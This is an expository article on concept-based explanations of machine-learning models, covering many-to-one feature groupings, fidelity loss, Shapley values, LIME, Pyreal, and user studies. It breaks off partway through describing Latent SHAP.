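# Grouping low-level features into concepts when explaining AI models: what readers gain and what fidelity is lost

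## What is a many-to-one map, and why can it not be undone?

Explainable AI tries to describe how a model arrives at its outputs in terms a person can follow. Most models compute with quantities that are hard for people to interpret. A face classifier takes in the color values of thousands of pixels, and a credit model may take in hundreds of columns about past accounts. Many explanation methods therefore replace many low-level quantities with a few higher-level ones. The result is easier to read, but the replacement also merges inputs that the model may treat differently. How much this matters depends on the model, the grouping and the data, and in simple cases it can be calculated exactly.

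### Features and concepts

A feature is a low-level quantity that a model works with, such as a pixel, a table column or a learned direction inside a network. A concept is a higher-level quantity used in an explanation. *Latent SHAP* (Bitton, Malach and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a classifier that rates photographs of faces as attractive or not. Its features are raw pixels, and highlighting the influential ones tells a reader little. "Smiling," "arched eyebrows" and "wearing earrings" are concepts, and a reader can at least dispute an explanation that uses them.

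Features also exist inside a model. A neural network processes its input in layers, and an activation is the list of numbers it holds at one layer and position. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of VGG-16, an image-recognition network. Its fifth convolution layer holds 7 × 7 × 512 numbers, or about 25,000, for a picture of 224 × 224 pixels. An explanation of that layer may use only ten concepts.

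*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a function that assigns every input a number between 0 and 1, where 0 means the concept is absent, 1 means it is present, and values in between express degrees. Some methods store a concept internally as a list of numbers, and the paper notes that this list can contain information beyond the concept's presence. A reader who sees only "smiling: 0.8" does not get that information.

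### Maps, preimages and inverses

A map is a rule that assigns exactly one result to each input. It is many-to-one if several inputs get the same result. The preimage of a result is the set of all inputs that get that result.

Credit scoring is one example. In the United States, a lender that turns down an application must state its "principal reasons." *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a procedure for choosing those reasons, proposed by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo. The procedure first groups related features into factors that a lender can communicate to the applicant, so several measures of credit history may form one factor.

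In a much smaller version, a model computes a risk score from two yes-or-no features, adding 10 points for late card payments and 30 points for late mortgage payments. All four combinations are equally common among applicants, so the scores 0, 10, 30 and 40 each occur a quarter of the time. The explanation uses a single concept, the number of kinds of lateness, which can be 0, 1 or 2. The preimage of 0 contains one input (no lateness), and so does the preimage of 2 (both kinds). The preimage of 1 contains two inputs, late on cards only (score 10) and late on the mortgage only (score 30).

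An inverse is a rule that takes each result of a map back to the input it came from. The count has no inverse. Given a count of 1, an inverse would have to return both "cards only" and "mortgage only," because both inputs have a count of 1. A rule returns only one answer, so it would be wrong for one of the two applicants. The same argument applies to any map that gives two inputs the same result, and more computing power cannot change this. One can still guess, for instance by picking the more common input, but the guess will sometimes be wrong.

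Bitton and colleagues make this point about explanations in general. They write that transformations that abstract or aggregate will likely map several low-level features to the same high-level one and are therefore "inherently un-invertible." Their method is meant to get around this obstacle. Their reasoning needs a small refinement, because combining several features into one number does not by itself lose information. The risk score in the example combines two features but has an inverse, because each of its four values comes from exactly one combination. The count has no inverse because two combinations share a value. Readable concepts nearly always have values shared in this way. A great many different photographs, for example, qualify as "smiling."

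### When grouping loses nothing

An explanation that uses a map without an inverse can still account perfectly for a model's outputs. If each kind of lateness in the example added 20 points instead, the count would still merge the two applicants with one kind of lateness, but both would score 20, and the rule "20 points per kind" would give every output exactly.

In general, an account that uses only the concept can reproduce the model only if the model's output is constant within every preimage. If it is, a list of the output for each concept value reproduces the model. Otherwise, some preimage contains two inputs with different outputs, and the account gives both the same prediction, which must be wrong for at least one of them.

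Statisticians would call a concept that meets this condition a sufficient statistic for the output, because once its value is known, the rest of the input does not help predict the output. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) bases its definition of "sufficient" concepts on this idea and concludes that when the condition fails, the model is probably using information that the concepts do not capture. Theories of causal explanation have a similar condition. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) allows two low-level values to share a high-level value only if they have the same downstream effects.

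The condition can fail badly even when an explanation leaves out very little. Yeh and colleagues imagine a model with several yes-or-no concepts, each as random as a coin toss, that outputs 1 if an odd number of them are present and 0 otherwise. Someone who knows all the concepts can compute the output, but someone missing even one can do no better than chance. Yeh and colleagues' "completeness score" runs from 0, where the best prediction from the concepts is no more accurate than random guessing, to 1, where it is as accurate as the model itself. If the model has ten concepts, an explanation could correctly name nine and still score 0.

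### The smallest possible error

Fidelity is how closely the outputs predicted from an explanation match the model's actual outputs. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the mathematical definitions in use, expresses fidelity as a loss that compares the two outputs over a set of inputs. The loss can be any measure of disagreement. Squared error is a common choice, and it lets us calculate exactly the best fidelity that an explanation using a given set of concepts could achieve.

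Let X be an input drawn at random from the data, f(X) the model's output and C the concept value of X. If the explanation has several concepts, C stands for all their values together. An account that uses only the concepts is some rule g that predicts the output g(C). Let m(C) be the average output within the preimage of C. The error of the prediction then splits in two:

f(X) − g(C) = (f(X) − m(C)) + (m(C) − g(C))

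Now square both sides and average over the data. Within any one preimage, m(C) − g(C) is constant while f(X) − m(C) averages to zero, so their product drops out. What remains is

E[(f(X) − g(C))²] = E[Var(f(X) | C)] + E[(m(C) − g(C))²]

E denotes the average over the data. Var(f(X) | C) is the variance of the output within a preimage, meaning the average squared distance from that preimage's mean. The choice of g affects only the last term, which is zero when g predicts the mean of each preimage. The smallest possible squared error of any account in these concepts is therefore

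E[Var(f(X) | C)]

or, in words, the average variance of the output within preimages. It is zero exactly when the output is constant within every preimage that occurs in the data. Kůr and colleagues call the smallest achievable error the "model completeness error." They state it as a root-mean-square error, which for a single output and an unrestricted choice of g is the square root of this quantity. The fidelity error of a particular explanation in the same concepts can be larger but never smaller.

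In the late-payment example, the preimages of 0 and 2 contain one input each, so they have no variance. The preimage of 1 contains the scores 10 and 30, which have a mean of 20 and a variance of 100. Half of all applicants fall into this preimage, so the smallest possible squared error is 50. If an analyst explains the score as "15 points per kind of lateness," the squared error is 87.5. Changing the rule to 20 points per kind lowers the error to 50, and no rule based only on the count can lower it further.

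A squared error of 50 means little without a scale. The natural comparison is with the variance of the output over all inputs, which is the error of always guessing the overall mean. The fraction of variance explained is

1 − E[Var(f(X) | C)] / Var(f(X))

The fraction of variance explained is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for a description that is no better than guessing the mean. The scores 0, 10, 30 and 40 have a mean of 20 and a variance of 250. The count leaves 50 of that variance unexplained, so it explains 1 − 50/250, or 80%.

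Information theory can also measure how much of the input a concept preserves, regardless of what the model does with it. The unit is the bit, which is the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. The two lateness features together hold 2 bits. A count of 0 or 2 identifies the input completely, but a count of 1, which occurs half the time, leaves two equally likely possibilities. The count therefore loses half a bit on average and keeps 1.5. A coarser concept, "any lateness," merges three of the four combinations and keeps only 0.81 bits.

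| What the explanation records | Bits kept (of 2) | Smallest squared error | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds separately | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| Number of kinds (0, 1 or 2) | 1.5 | 50 | 80% |
| Late mortgage payments only | 1 | 25 | 90% |
| Any lateness (yes or no) | 0.81 | 116.7 | 53% |

The two measures can disagree. Recording only late mortgage payments keeps fewer bits than the count but explains more of the variance, because it preserves the distinction that most of the score depends on. If each kind carried 20 points, the count would still keep 1.5 bits but would explain all of the variance. At the opposite extreme, nine of the ten bits in the odd-or-even model of Yeh and colleagues explain none of the variance. The number of details an explanation omits is therefore a poor guide to its fidelity unless the reader also knows how the model uses them.

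### How the loss depends on the data

These formulas average over inputs weighted by how often they occur, so the same model and concept can have a different loss in a different population. Suppose only one applicant in ten has exactly one kind of lateness, split evenly between cards and mortgages, and the rest are split evenly between no lateness and both kinds. The smallest squared error for the count then falls from 50 to 10, and the variance explained rises from 80% to about 97%.

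If the two kinds of lateness always occur together, the loss is zero, because the only scores are 0 and 40 and the concept "any lateness" predicts them perfectly. If every applicant has exactly one kind, the count is always 1 and explains none of the difference in their scores. Kůr and colleagues therefore define all their errors relative to a probability distribution over inputs, and note that a guarantee computed on a dataset is a guarantee for that dataset. A lender who had checked "40 points for any lateness" on applicants with both kinds or neither would find no error, but the first applicant with only a late card payment would score 10 instead of the predicted 40.

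### Fidelity and faithfulness

The account "40 points for any lateness" has perfect fidelity among applicants with both kinds of lateness or neither. But it is not faithful, meaning that it does not describe how the model reaches its output, because the model adds 10 points for card lateness and 30 for mortgage lateness. An analyst can show this by intervening, which means setting a variable to a chosen value, instead of observing it, and seeing what changes. If the analyst sets the card feature to "late" and the mortgage feature to "on time," a combination that never occurs in this population, the output will be 10, not the 40 expected from the account.

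Interventions on the input do not settle every question of faithfulness. A program that looks up the score in a table of four entries gives the same output on every possible input as a program that adds 10 and 30. The statement "it adds the points for each kind" is true only of the second program, and telling the two apart requires examining their intermediate steps. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's underlying reasoning process. It says that because nobody can observe that process directly, researchers rely on proxies with differing assumptions, and their conclusions can vary. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) instead uses a behavioral definition, under which a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. By that standard,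 one explanation could serve equally well for both programs.

Researchers have not settled on a vocabulary. Subhash and colleagues found papers that use one term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity, and they treat fidelity and faithfulness as a single property. Shanklin and colleagues also report that some authors use the words as synonyms. They argue that asking for faithfulness is incomplete until someone specifies what an explanation claims. A list of important features could mean that the output depends on those features, or that those features are enough to produce it. Tests for these two claims can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Reserving "fidelity" for matching outputs and "faithfulness" for describing the process does not resolve that dispute, but it keeps readers from taking a good match as proof of a correct description.

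### Attribution and the Shapley value

Many explanations consist of attributions, numbers that each represent how much a feature or concept contributed to one output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the Shapley value as the most extensively studied of the many ways to compute an attribution. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players.

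The calculation starts with every feature absent and introduces them one at a time. A feature's added effect is the change in the prediction when that feature comes in. This can depend on which features are already present, so the Shapley value averages the added effect over all orders in which the features could come in. Let d be the number of features, and let v(S) be the prediction when only the features in a set S are present. The Shapley value of feature i is

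φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second factor is the added effect of i. The fraction in front of it is the share of all d! orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Shapley proved that no other rule has all four of these properties: the attributions add up to the total change in the prediction; two interchangeable features receive equal amounts; a feature that never changes the prediction receives zero; and adding two games together adds their attributions. An exact calculation requires v for all 2^d sets of features, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible above about 20 features.

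The formula does not specify what it means for a feature to be absent. One option is to replace the feature with a fixed reference value. Sarpong and Commey use the model x₁ × x₂ at the point (1, 1) to show how the choice of reference affects the credit each feature receives. With (0, 0) as the reference, changing either feature alone leaves the output at 0, so each receives ½. With (1, 0) as the reference, only the second feature changes, so it receives all the credit. Both answers are correct relative to their reference.

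Another option is to average over values from the data. For a model that adds up weighted features, the Shapley value of a feature is then its weight times the difference between its value and its mean, a formula that appears in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026). In the original late-payment example, each feature is 0 half the time and 1 otherwise, so both means are ½. For an applicant who is late on both, cards receive 10 × ½ = 5 and the mortgage receives 30 × ½ = 15. These add up to 20, the difference between the applicant's score of 40 and the average score of 20.

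That calculation draws the absent feature without regard to the present one. A third option is to draw it only from applicants who share the present feature's value. Sarpong and Commey note that the two averaging methods are guaranteed to agree only when features are independent. If the two kinds of lateness always occur together, the short formula still gives 5 and 15, but conditioning on the present feature gives 10 and 10, because either kind of lateness then reveals the other.

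Grouping affects attributions as well as predictions. In the example with four equally common combinations, an applicant who is late only on the mortgage has attributions of −5 for cards and +15 for the mortgage, and a score 10 points above average. An applicant who is late only on cards has attributions of +5 for cards and −15 for the mortgage, and a score 10 points below average. Both have a count of 1. The best prediction from that count is 20, which is also the average over all applicants, so the attribution to "number of kinds of lateness" is zero for both.

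## What do readers gain from concepts, and what does the gain cost?

An explanation that counts kinds of lateness treats two applicants alike even though the model scores them 20 points apart. Designers accept such losses of fidelity because a person has to read the explanation. Researchers have measured both what readers gain and how much fidelity is lost, but seldom in the same experiment.

### The case for grouping

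Concepts shorten an explanation. Subhash and colleagues define an explanation's complexity as the cognitive effort needed to understand it, and find that most formulas for complexity measure some notion of size. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which people preferred to see at most 32 concepts, even if the model used more.

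Concepts can also show which property of an image a classifier responded to when a pixel map cannot. In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) imagine a classifier that labels a photograph of a red sports car "positive." A map of the influential pixels would highlight the car but would not show whether the classifier responded to a car, to the color red or to sportiness, so a reader could not predict its output for a red bicycle.

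Grouping helps less clearly when readers want to act on an explanation. Subhash and colleagues compare a loan applicant with a heart patient, who both want to know what to change. Their lists should be fairly short, and each item should change the output if the person acts on it. Grouping shortens the list but can make the advice less exact. In the late-payment example, an applicant with both kinds of lateness who clears one lowers the score by either 10 or 30 points, and the count does not show which.

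### Translating an explanation for its reader

*Pyreal* (Zytek, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes software that rewrites explanations in terms chosen for the reader. It builds on *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek and other colleagues, 2022), which introduced the "interpretable feature space," the data format that end users understand most easily. What counts as interpretable depends on the reader's expertise, so developers have to work it out with the people who will use the explanation.

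Pyreal distinguishes four formats, which Zytek and colleagues illustrate with the location of a block of houses in California:

| Format | How it records the location |
|---|---|
| Original data | Latitude 37.7, longitude −122.5 |
| Ready for the model | A yes-or-no column for each neighborhood, with "yes" for Oceanview |
| Ready for the explanation algorithm | Neighborhood: Oceanview |
| Interpretable | Neighborhood: Oceanview (San Francisco) |

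The third format exists because some algorithms measure a feature's importance by shuffling its values. If an algorithm shuffled the yes-or-no columns separately, it could put a block in two neighborhoods or in none.

Pyreal converts the data into the format the algorithm needs, runs the algorithm, and converts the resulting explanation back to the original features and then into the reader's terms. Each conversion of the data needs a matching rule for converting explanations. If a developer rescaled a column, its attribution stays the same. If they split a category into yes-or-no columns, Pyreal adds up the attributions of those columns. If they merged several categories into a broader one, each original category receives the broader category's attribution.

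Some conversions have no such rule. Zytek and colleagues note that when a step aggregates several features, reversing the aggregation in an explanation may be impossible. In that case, Pyreal skips the step or stops converting.

Some changes make an explanation easier to read without merging different inputs. In one of Zytek and colleagues' examples, Pyreal replaces a median income of "1.23" with "$34,231." This only changes the units, so no information is lost. Replacing coordinates with a neighborhood does merge different inputs, and a model that uses coordinates may treat two blocks in the same neighborhood differently. Zytek and colleagues leave a formal check of the fidelity of converted explanations to future work.

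### How readers rated the result

Zytek and colleagues recruited 94 people online, 30 of whom had worked in real estate, and showed them explanations of two models. One model predicted house prices, and the other predicted whether a student would pass a class. All the explanations used SHAP, a method based on Shapley values. Each person saw five plots from one model in Pyreal's format and five from the other in the format that model used, and rated each plot's usefulness from 1 to 5.

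| Participants | Pyreal's format | Model's format |
|---|---|---|
| No real-estate work, little data experience (28 people) | 3.06 | 2.40 |
| No real-estate work, more data experience (36 people) | 2.73 | 3.01 |
| Real-estate experience (30 people, housing plots only) | 2.88 | 2.72 |

The readers for whom Zytek and colleagues designed Pyreal gained most, but people used to working with data rated the model's own format higher. In a second study, 20 new participants compared the two versions side by side and picked the more useful one. Those with little data experience chose Pyreal's version in 110 of 120 pairs. The others chose it in 61 of 80, which is hard to reconcile with the first study's ratings.

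In written comments, 23 people with little data experience criticized plots in the model's format, and 21 of them had trouble with the features or their rescaled values. One asked, "what does -0.58 bedrooms mean?" Only one commenter objected to something Pyreal had removed, writing that a neighborhood was not an "accurate location." Much of the measured gain may therefore come from restoring units and names, which loses no fidelity. The study did not test this separately from the effect of removing information.

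Participants also questioned the model's logic in seven comments on Pyreal's plots, compared with one comment on the other plots. A typical objection was that median income had too much influence on the price. This suggests that participants understood enough to disagree with the model, but the study did not test whether they made better decisions.

### Do concepts improve decisions?

Furby and colleagues measured people's decisions, using models that first predict a set of concepts and then compute an answer from those concepts alone. In one experiment, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played Blackjack with advice from such a model. Its concepts included the total of the player's hand and the dealer's first card. Some players saw only the suggested move, some also saw the concepts, and some could change the concepts and see how the suggestion changed. Half the players in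 each condition had a less accurate model. The researchers scored each move against a published strategy guide.

| What players saw | Correct moves, accurate model | Correct moves, less accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Suggested move and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |

Players made the correct move 74.4% of the time with the model switched off. The advantage of seeing concepts was statistically significant in a one-tailed test (p = 0.042), which looks for a difference in one direction only. A two-tailed test would have given about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Being able to change concepts brought no significant further gain. Seeing concepts also made players agree with the model more often, and Furby and colleagues warn that this trust was sometimes misplaced. Overall, they conclude that closer agreement did not significantly increase accuracy.

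In the second experiment, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images, with help from a model that was right on 70% of them. Doctors who could see and change concepts were right 75% of the time. Those who also had a map of influential pixels were right 81.7% of the time, but the difference was not statistically significant in this small group. Every doctor saw concepts, so the experiment cannot show whether concepts helped. On images where doctors had tried changing a concept, they agreed with the model's original diagnosis 66% of the time, compared with 82% on the other images. Testing the model may have made them more cautious, or they may have tested it on the cases they already doubted.

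Other recent studies tested understanding, and a reader could pass such tests without making better decisions. *VisionLogic* (2025) tested whether people could study explanations of a model and then predict its output on new images. *ConEx* (2026) had 58 people match a highlighted concept to one of five candidates and describe the concepts they recognized. *FaCT* (2025) collected 38 complete responses to a survey about how interpretable a model's concepts were.

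In *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, Müller (2025) examined whether readers can tell a harmless simplification from an error. Thirty-three people rated a simulated AI that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger. The AI illustrated each concept with five image snippets. For a photograph of someone walking on the tracks, a precise concept showed people walking on tracks. A generalization showed people doing various things on tracks, omitting the specific action, which hardly affects the danger. A third version always showed the wrong action, such as standing, and a fourth showed people walking in various places, on or off the tracks.

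| Concept shown | Mean rating of the AI (0–100) |
|---|---|
| Precise | 62.8 |
| Generalization over actions | 54.8 |
| Consistently wrong action | 56.6 |
| Position relative to the tracks varies | 39.9 |
| Irrelevant, such as matching clothing | 31.9 |

Participants noticed when a concept left out position relative to the tracks, the most important detail. But they rated a sensible generalization no higher than a consistent mistake. They judged each decision before they saw its concepts, so these ratings cannot show whether concepts helped anyone catch a wrong decision. The follow-up, *When more precision is worse* (2026), used the same order, so it has the same limitation.

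### Measuring readability against fidelity

*UFO* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) varied the readability of explanations for image networks that classify scenes, and measured how well the explanations reproduced the networks. Each explanation translated a network's internal features into at most 16 or 32 concepts, such as "bed" or "sky," and then predicted the network's output as a weighted sum of those concepts.

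The explanation could state a concept in three ways. The most readable was "present" or "absent," taken from labels that people had given the images. The next was a probability, and the least readable was a number of any size. The explanation could also try to reproduce either the network's full set of class scores or only the class it chose, which makes six settings in total. Ramaswamy and colleagues measured fidelity, which they call "faithfulness," as the distance between the explanation's outputs and the network's, so lower numbers are better.

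| How a concept is stated | Indoor/outdoor model: all scores | Indoor/outdoor model: chosen class | 16-category model: all scores | 16-category model: chosen class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present or absent | 4.20 | 7.13 | 2.95 | 12.59 |
| Probability | 6.79 | 5.00 | 2.54 | 7.81 |
| Any number | 0.93 | 15.08 | 1.26 | 9.81 |

For a model with 365 scene types, restricting concept values from any number to "present or absent" raised the distance from 2.20 to 4.12 when the target was all scores, and from 23.80 to 60.43 when the target was the chosen class.

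Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations lose faithfulness as they become more understandable. Five of the six comparisons between the most and least readable versions fit this conclusion. The exception is the indoor/outdoor model with the chosen class as target, where the most readable version was less than half as far from the model as the least readable. Probabilities also do not always fall between the two. The "all scores" results are the fairer test, because an explanation that targets only the chosen class is not designed to match the other scores. In those results, the most readable version was 1.9 to 4.5 times as far from the model as the least readable.

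The choice of setting also changed the reasons given to the reader. With concepts stated as present or absent, the three most important concepts for "bedroom" were bed, building (which counted against it) and pillow when the target was all scores, but cap, buffet and saucepan when the target was the chosen class. Two settings typically shared only one or two of their ten most important concepts for a scene.

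### Making concepts preserve the prediction

UFO uses concepts that people have already labeled. Other methods extract concepts from a network's activations, and they can lose fidelity even when they describe those activations closely. The usual technique approximates a table of activations A by a product UWᵀ, where W holds a small number of concepts, each a list of non-negative numbers, and U records how strongly each concept is present in each image. But the rest of the network may be very sensitive to the small differences between A and UWᵀ.

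Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, add a penalty for changing the prediction. Their method minimizes

½‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ · KL(h(A) ‖ h(UWᵀ))

The first term measures the error in the activations. In the second term, h is the part of the network that turns activations into class probabilities, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when two sets of probabilities are identical. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. By Pinsker's inequality, the absolute changes in the probabilities add up to at most √(2 × KL).

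Bhusal and colleagues compared FACE with two earlier methods, ICE and CRAFT, using 25 concepts per class. These are the results for ResNet-34, an image network, on ImageNet, a standard photograph collection:

| Method | Error in activations | Divergence of predictions |
|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 |
| CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 |
| FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 |

ICE reproduced the activations best but the predictions worst. FACE did the reverse, although its lead over CRAFT on predictions was small here. On a collection of celebrity faces the lead was much larger, with a divergence of 0.021 against CRAFT's 0.110. Even a divergence of 0.220 is not negligible, because the inequality then allows up to about a third of the probability to move to other classes.

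Replacing the network's activations with ones reconstructed from concepts can severely reduce its accuracy on individual classes. Bhusal and colleagues tested this on images that the network had originally classified correctly. It still recognized only 40% of the trains when they used CRAFT's concepts, but it classified every image correctly in all the tested classes when they used FACE's.

The concepts that preserve predictions may not be the ones a reader expects. For pictures of rabbits, CRAFT ranked the head first, while FACE ranked the body fur first. Bhusal and colleagues did not test their concepts on people, so the effect of the penalty on readability is unknown.

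### Matching the reader and matching the model

Factorization returns concepts as lists of numbers, and a person has to look at example images and name them, which adds another possible source of error. An explanation's concepts can match the reader's without matching the model's internal representation, and vice versa. Marconato and colleagues call the first match alignment and the second faithfulness.

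The late-payment model illustrates both failures. "Any lateness" means what an applicant would expect, but it is not faithful to the model. If a lender instead reports the exact risk score under the name "payment trouble," the number matches the model perfectly, but an applicant might reasonably think it includes late rent, which the model doesn't use.

Marconato and colleagues define a test for whether the concepts in an explanation align with the reader's own concepts, such as size or color. Each concept in the explanation should respond to only one of the reader's concepts, and should either only rise or only fall as the value of the reader's concept increases. The reader can then safely use the same name for both. The result depends on the reader, since a term such as "intraepithelial" may be essential to a doctor and meaningless to a patient.

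A familiar name can discourage readers from checking what it means. In the Pyreal study, each row of the housing data described a block, and the instructions said so. Yet some real-estate professionals read the familiar feature names as describing a single house. One took "number of households" to mean households living in one home, and another could not understand why there were 190 bedrooms.

A mismatch can also arise inside the model, where readers would not see it. Marconato and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a network to report the shape and size of a white figure that was always in the center of the image, then moved the figure toward one of two corners. A classifier given only the "shape" and "size" values predicted which corner the figure was near more accurately than chance, so those values also contained information about position. Researchers call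 this concept leakage.

Ramaswamy and colleagues note that a concept expressed as a probability or an unrestricted number can carry other information, possibly about unlabeled concepts. This leakage may account for part of the fidelity of UFO's least readable explanations. For example, the number in the entry "bed: 3.7" might improve the match with the model partly because it reflects more than the bed.

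## How can a model be questioned in concepts it does not take as input?

The most direct way to test whether a concept matters to a model is to change the concept and see whether the output changes. The Blackjack players described above could do this because their model computed its advice from concepts. Most models do not take concepts as input, so a user who wants a face classifier's output for "smiling" has to choose one of many possible photographs of smiling faces.

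The choice of input can decide the result. In the late-payment model, a count of 1 covers two inputs, with scores of 10 and 30. An analyst who wants the output for a count of 1 has to pick one of them or combine the two:

| Input used for a count of 1 | Outputs for counts 0, 1 and 2 | Resulting explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Late on cards only | 0, 10, 40 | The first kind of lateness adds 10 points, the second 30 |
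| Late on the mortgage only | 0, 30, 40 | The first kind adds 30 points, the second 10 |
| Average of both | 0, 20, 40 | Each kind adds 20 points |

All three explanations rest on real outputs of the same model.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It explains one output at a time and needs no access to the inside of the model. For a photograph, it works as follows:

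1. An algorithm divides the photograph into regions of adjacent, similar pixels, called super-pixels. A list with a 1 for every region stands for the original photograph.
2. LIME creates many variations of the list by switching a random selection of regions to 0.
3. It turns each list back into an image. Regions marked 1 keep their original pixels, and regions marked 0 become gray.
4. It runs the model on each image and records the output.
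5. It fits a simple formula that predicts these outputs from the lists. The formula is a weighted sum, and the weight of a region is its attribution.

The fit minimizes

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

Here z′ is a list, z is the image made from it, f(z) is the model's output and g(z′) is the formula's prediction. The factor π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) makes errors count more for images close to the original photograph x, which is why the explanation is called "local." D is a distance, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as that distance grows. The last term, Ω(g), penalizes complexity. LIME sets it to infinity for any formula that uses more than K regions and to zero otherwise, so K is the most regions a formula can use. Finding the best K regions exactly would take too long, so LIME selects them approximately, using the Lasso, and then calculates their weights.

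In step 3, LIME and SHAP need only a rule that returns some input with the requested concept values. This is a weaker requirement than the invertible transformation between the model's features and the reader's concepts that Bitton and colleagues write is necessary. Let c be the map from inputs to concept values, and let s be the rule, so that c(s(v)) = v for any requested values v. An inverse would also have to satisfy s(c(x)) = x for every input x, which is impossible when c is many-to-one. The rule s is a right inverse of c, and one exists for every many-to-one map because it only has to pick one member of each preimage. For example, there are countless ways to replace a region's original content, and LIME always makes the region gray.

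The obstacle is therefore practical. Painting a region gray is easy, but no simple formula produces a photograph of the same person with a smile. LIME avoids this difficulty by using concepts that are easy to switch off, but this leaves some behavior unexplained. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro." The reason for the label is the tone of the whole image, which a list of present and absent regions cannot express.

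Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME's accuracy on text, using classifiers that relied on at most ten words per review. LIME's explanations recovered more than 90% of those words on average. But text is the favorable case, since a classifier can still process a review after a word is deleted, while deleting a region of an image leaves a hole that has to be filled with something.

### Region size and fill color

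Sokol and Flach (2024), in *Interpretable representations in explainable AI*, examined the effects of using different fills to cover regions of an image. They took a photograph that a classifier labeled "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 84%, divided it into 11 regions, and covered all but one.

| Fill for the ten covered regions | Probability of "Eskimo dog" |
|---|---|
| None (original photograph) | 84% |
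| Mean color of each region | 78% |
| A different random color for each region | 56% |
| Black | 15% |

The ten regions together appear to hardly matter when they are filled with the mean color, but most of the prediction appears to depend on them when they are filled with black. The mean color, which LIME uses according to Sokol and Flach, works badly because it blurs the image instead of hiding it. Random colors still leave the outlines of the regions visible.

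They then ran a larger experiment on ImageNet photographs with 11 fills, dividing each image into between 5 and 40 regions and covering random selections of them. The mean color removed less information than any other fill, and its disadvantage grew with the number of regions. Small regions tend to have a nearly uniform color, so their mean looks much like the original. This fill therefore becomes less effective when an analyst uses smaller regions to get a more detailed explanation. The other ten fills gave similar results on average, but each can still fail on particular images, as when white is used to cover snow.

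In a well-known experiment from the LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a poor classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. Sokol and Flach doubt the explanations behind this result, because filling a patch of snow with its mean color leaves it off-white, so it still resembles snow. Their objection is reasonable in general, but here the explanation pointed to the right cue. Ribeiro and colleagues knew from how they had built the classifier, and from its predictions on 60 further images, that it responded to snow or a light background. A fill that resembles what it replaces would be more dangerous when nobody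 already knows which cue the classifier uses, because it could make an important background look irrelevant.

### From bins back to table values

Table columns need a different treatment. Sokol and Flach illustrate the usual method with a food that contains 70 grams of sugar per 100 grams. LIME first sorts the sugar column into bins, such as below 40, 40 to 80, and 80 or more. It then records a 1 for another food if it falls into the same bin as the explained one, and a 0 otherwise. Both steps give different sugar values the same result. In the second, foods with no sugar and foods made entirely of sugar both get a 0, because both fall outside the 40 to 80 bin.

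To run the model on a 0, LIME has to turn it back into a number. It picks one of the other bins at random and draws a value from it, so repeating the analysis can produce a different explanation of the same output. Sokol and Flach suggest sampling complete rows first and then converting them to bins, so that each 0 or 1 is computed from a known value and nothing has to be converted back. The drawback is that the analyst must take care to sample rows close to the one being explained.

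Sokol and Flach also compared two ways of choosing the bins. LIME's standard bins are quartiles, which divide each column into four groups of equal size without regard to the output. A decision tree places its boundaries where the output changes. The comparison scored both by how much the output varied within each cell of the resulting grid. For numerical outputs, this is the average variance within preimages from the first section. On a set of Boston house prices, a tree with 80 cells did better than quartile bins that occupied 441. On a diabetes dataset, the tree needed 224 cells to beat quartile bins that occupied 428. These scores use the true outcomes in the data rather than a model's outputs, so they compare the two kinds of bins in general and do not measure the fidelity of any particular explanation.

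Better bins do not guarantee a better explanation. Sokol and Flach show that when LIME fits a weighted sum to the 0s and 1s, the weights depend only on how many sampled rows fall into certain groups of cells and on the model's average output for those rows. Someone who controls the sample can therefore change the reported reasons without changing the model or the bins.

### Latent SHAP

Bitton and colleagues designed Latent SHAP for concepts such as "smiling," where a rule like LIME's gray fill is hard to write. The method uses only the forward map, from inputs to concepts, and this map can be a second neural network trained to recognize the concepts.

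To calculate Shapley values, SHAP gives absent concepts values from background examples. The resulting list might combine the smile and earrings of one face with the hair color of another, and the analyst may have no photograph that fits it. Latent SHAP estimates the model's output for such mixed lists in five steps:

1. It draws a background sample of inputs and converts each one to a list of concept values.
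2. It builds the mixed lists, taking some values from the explained input and the rest from the background sample.
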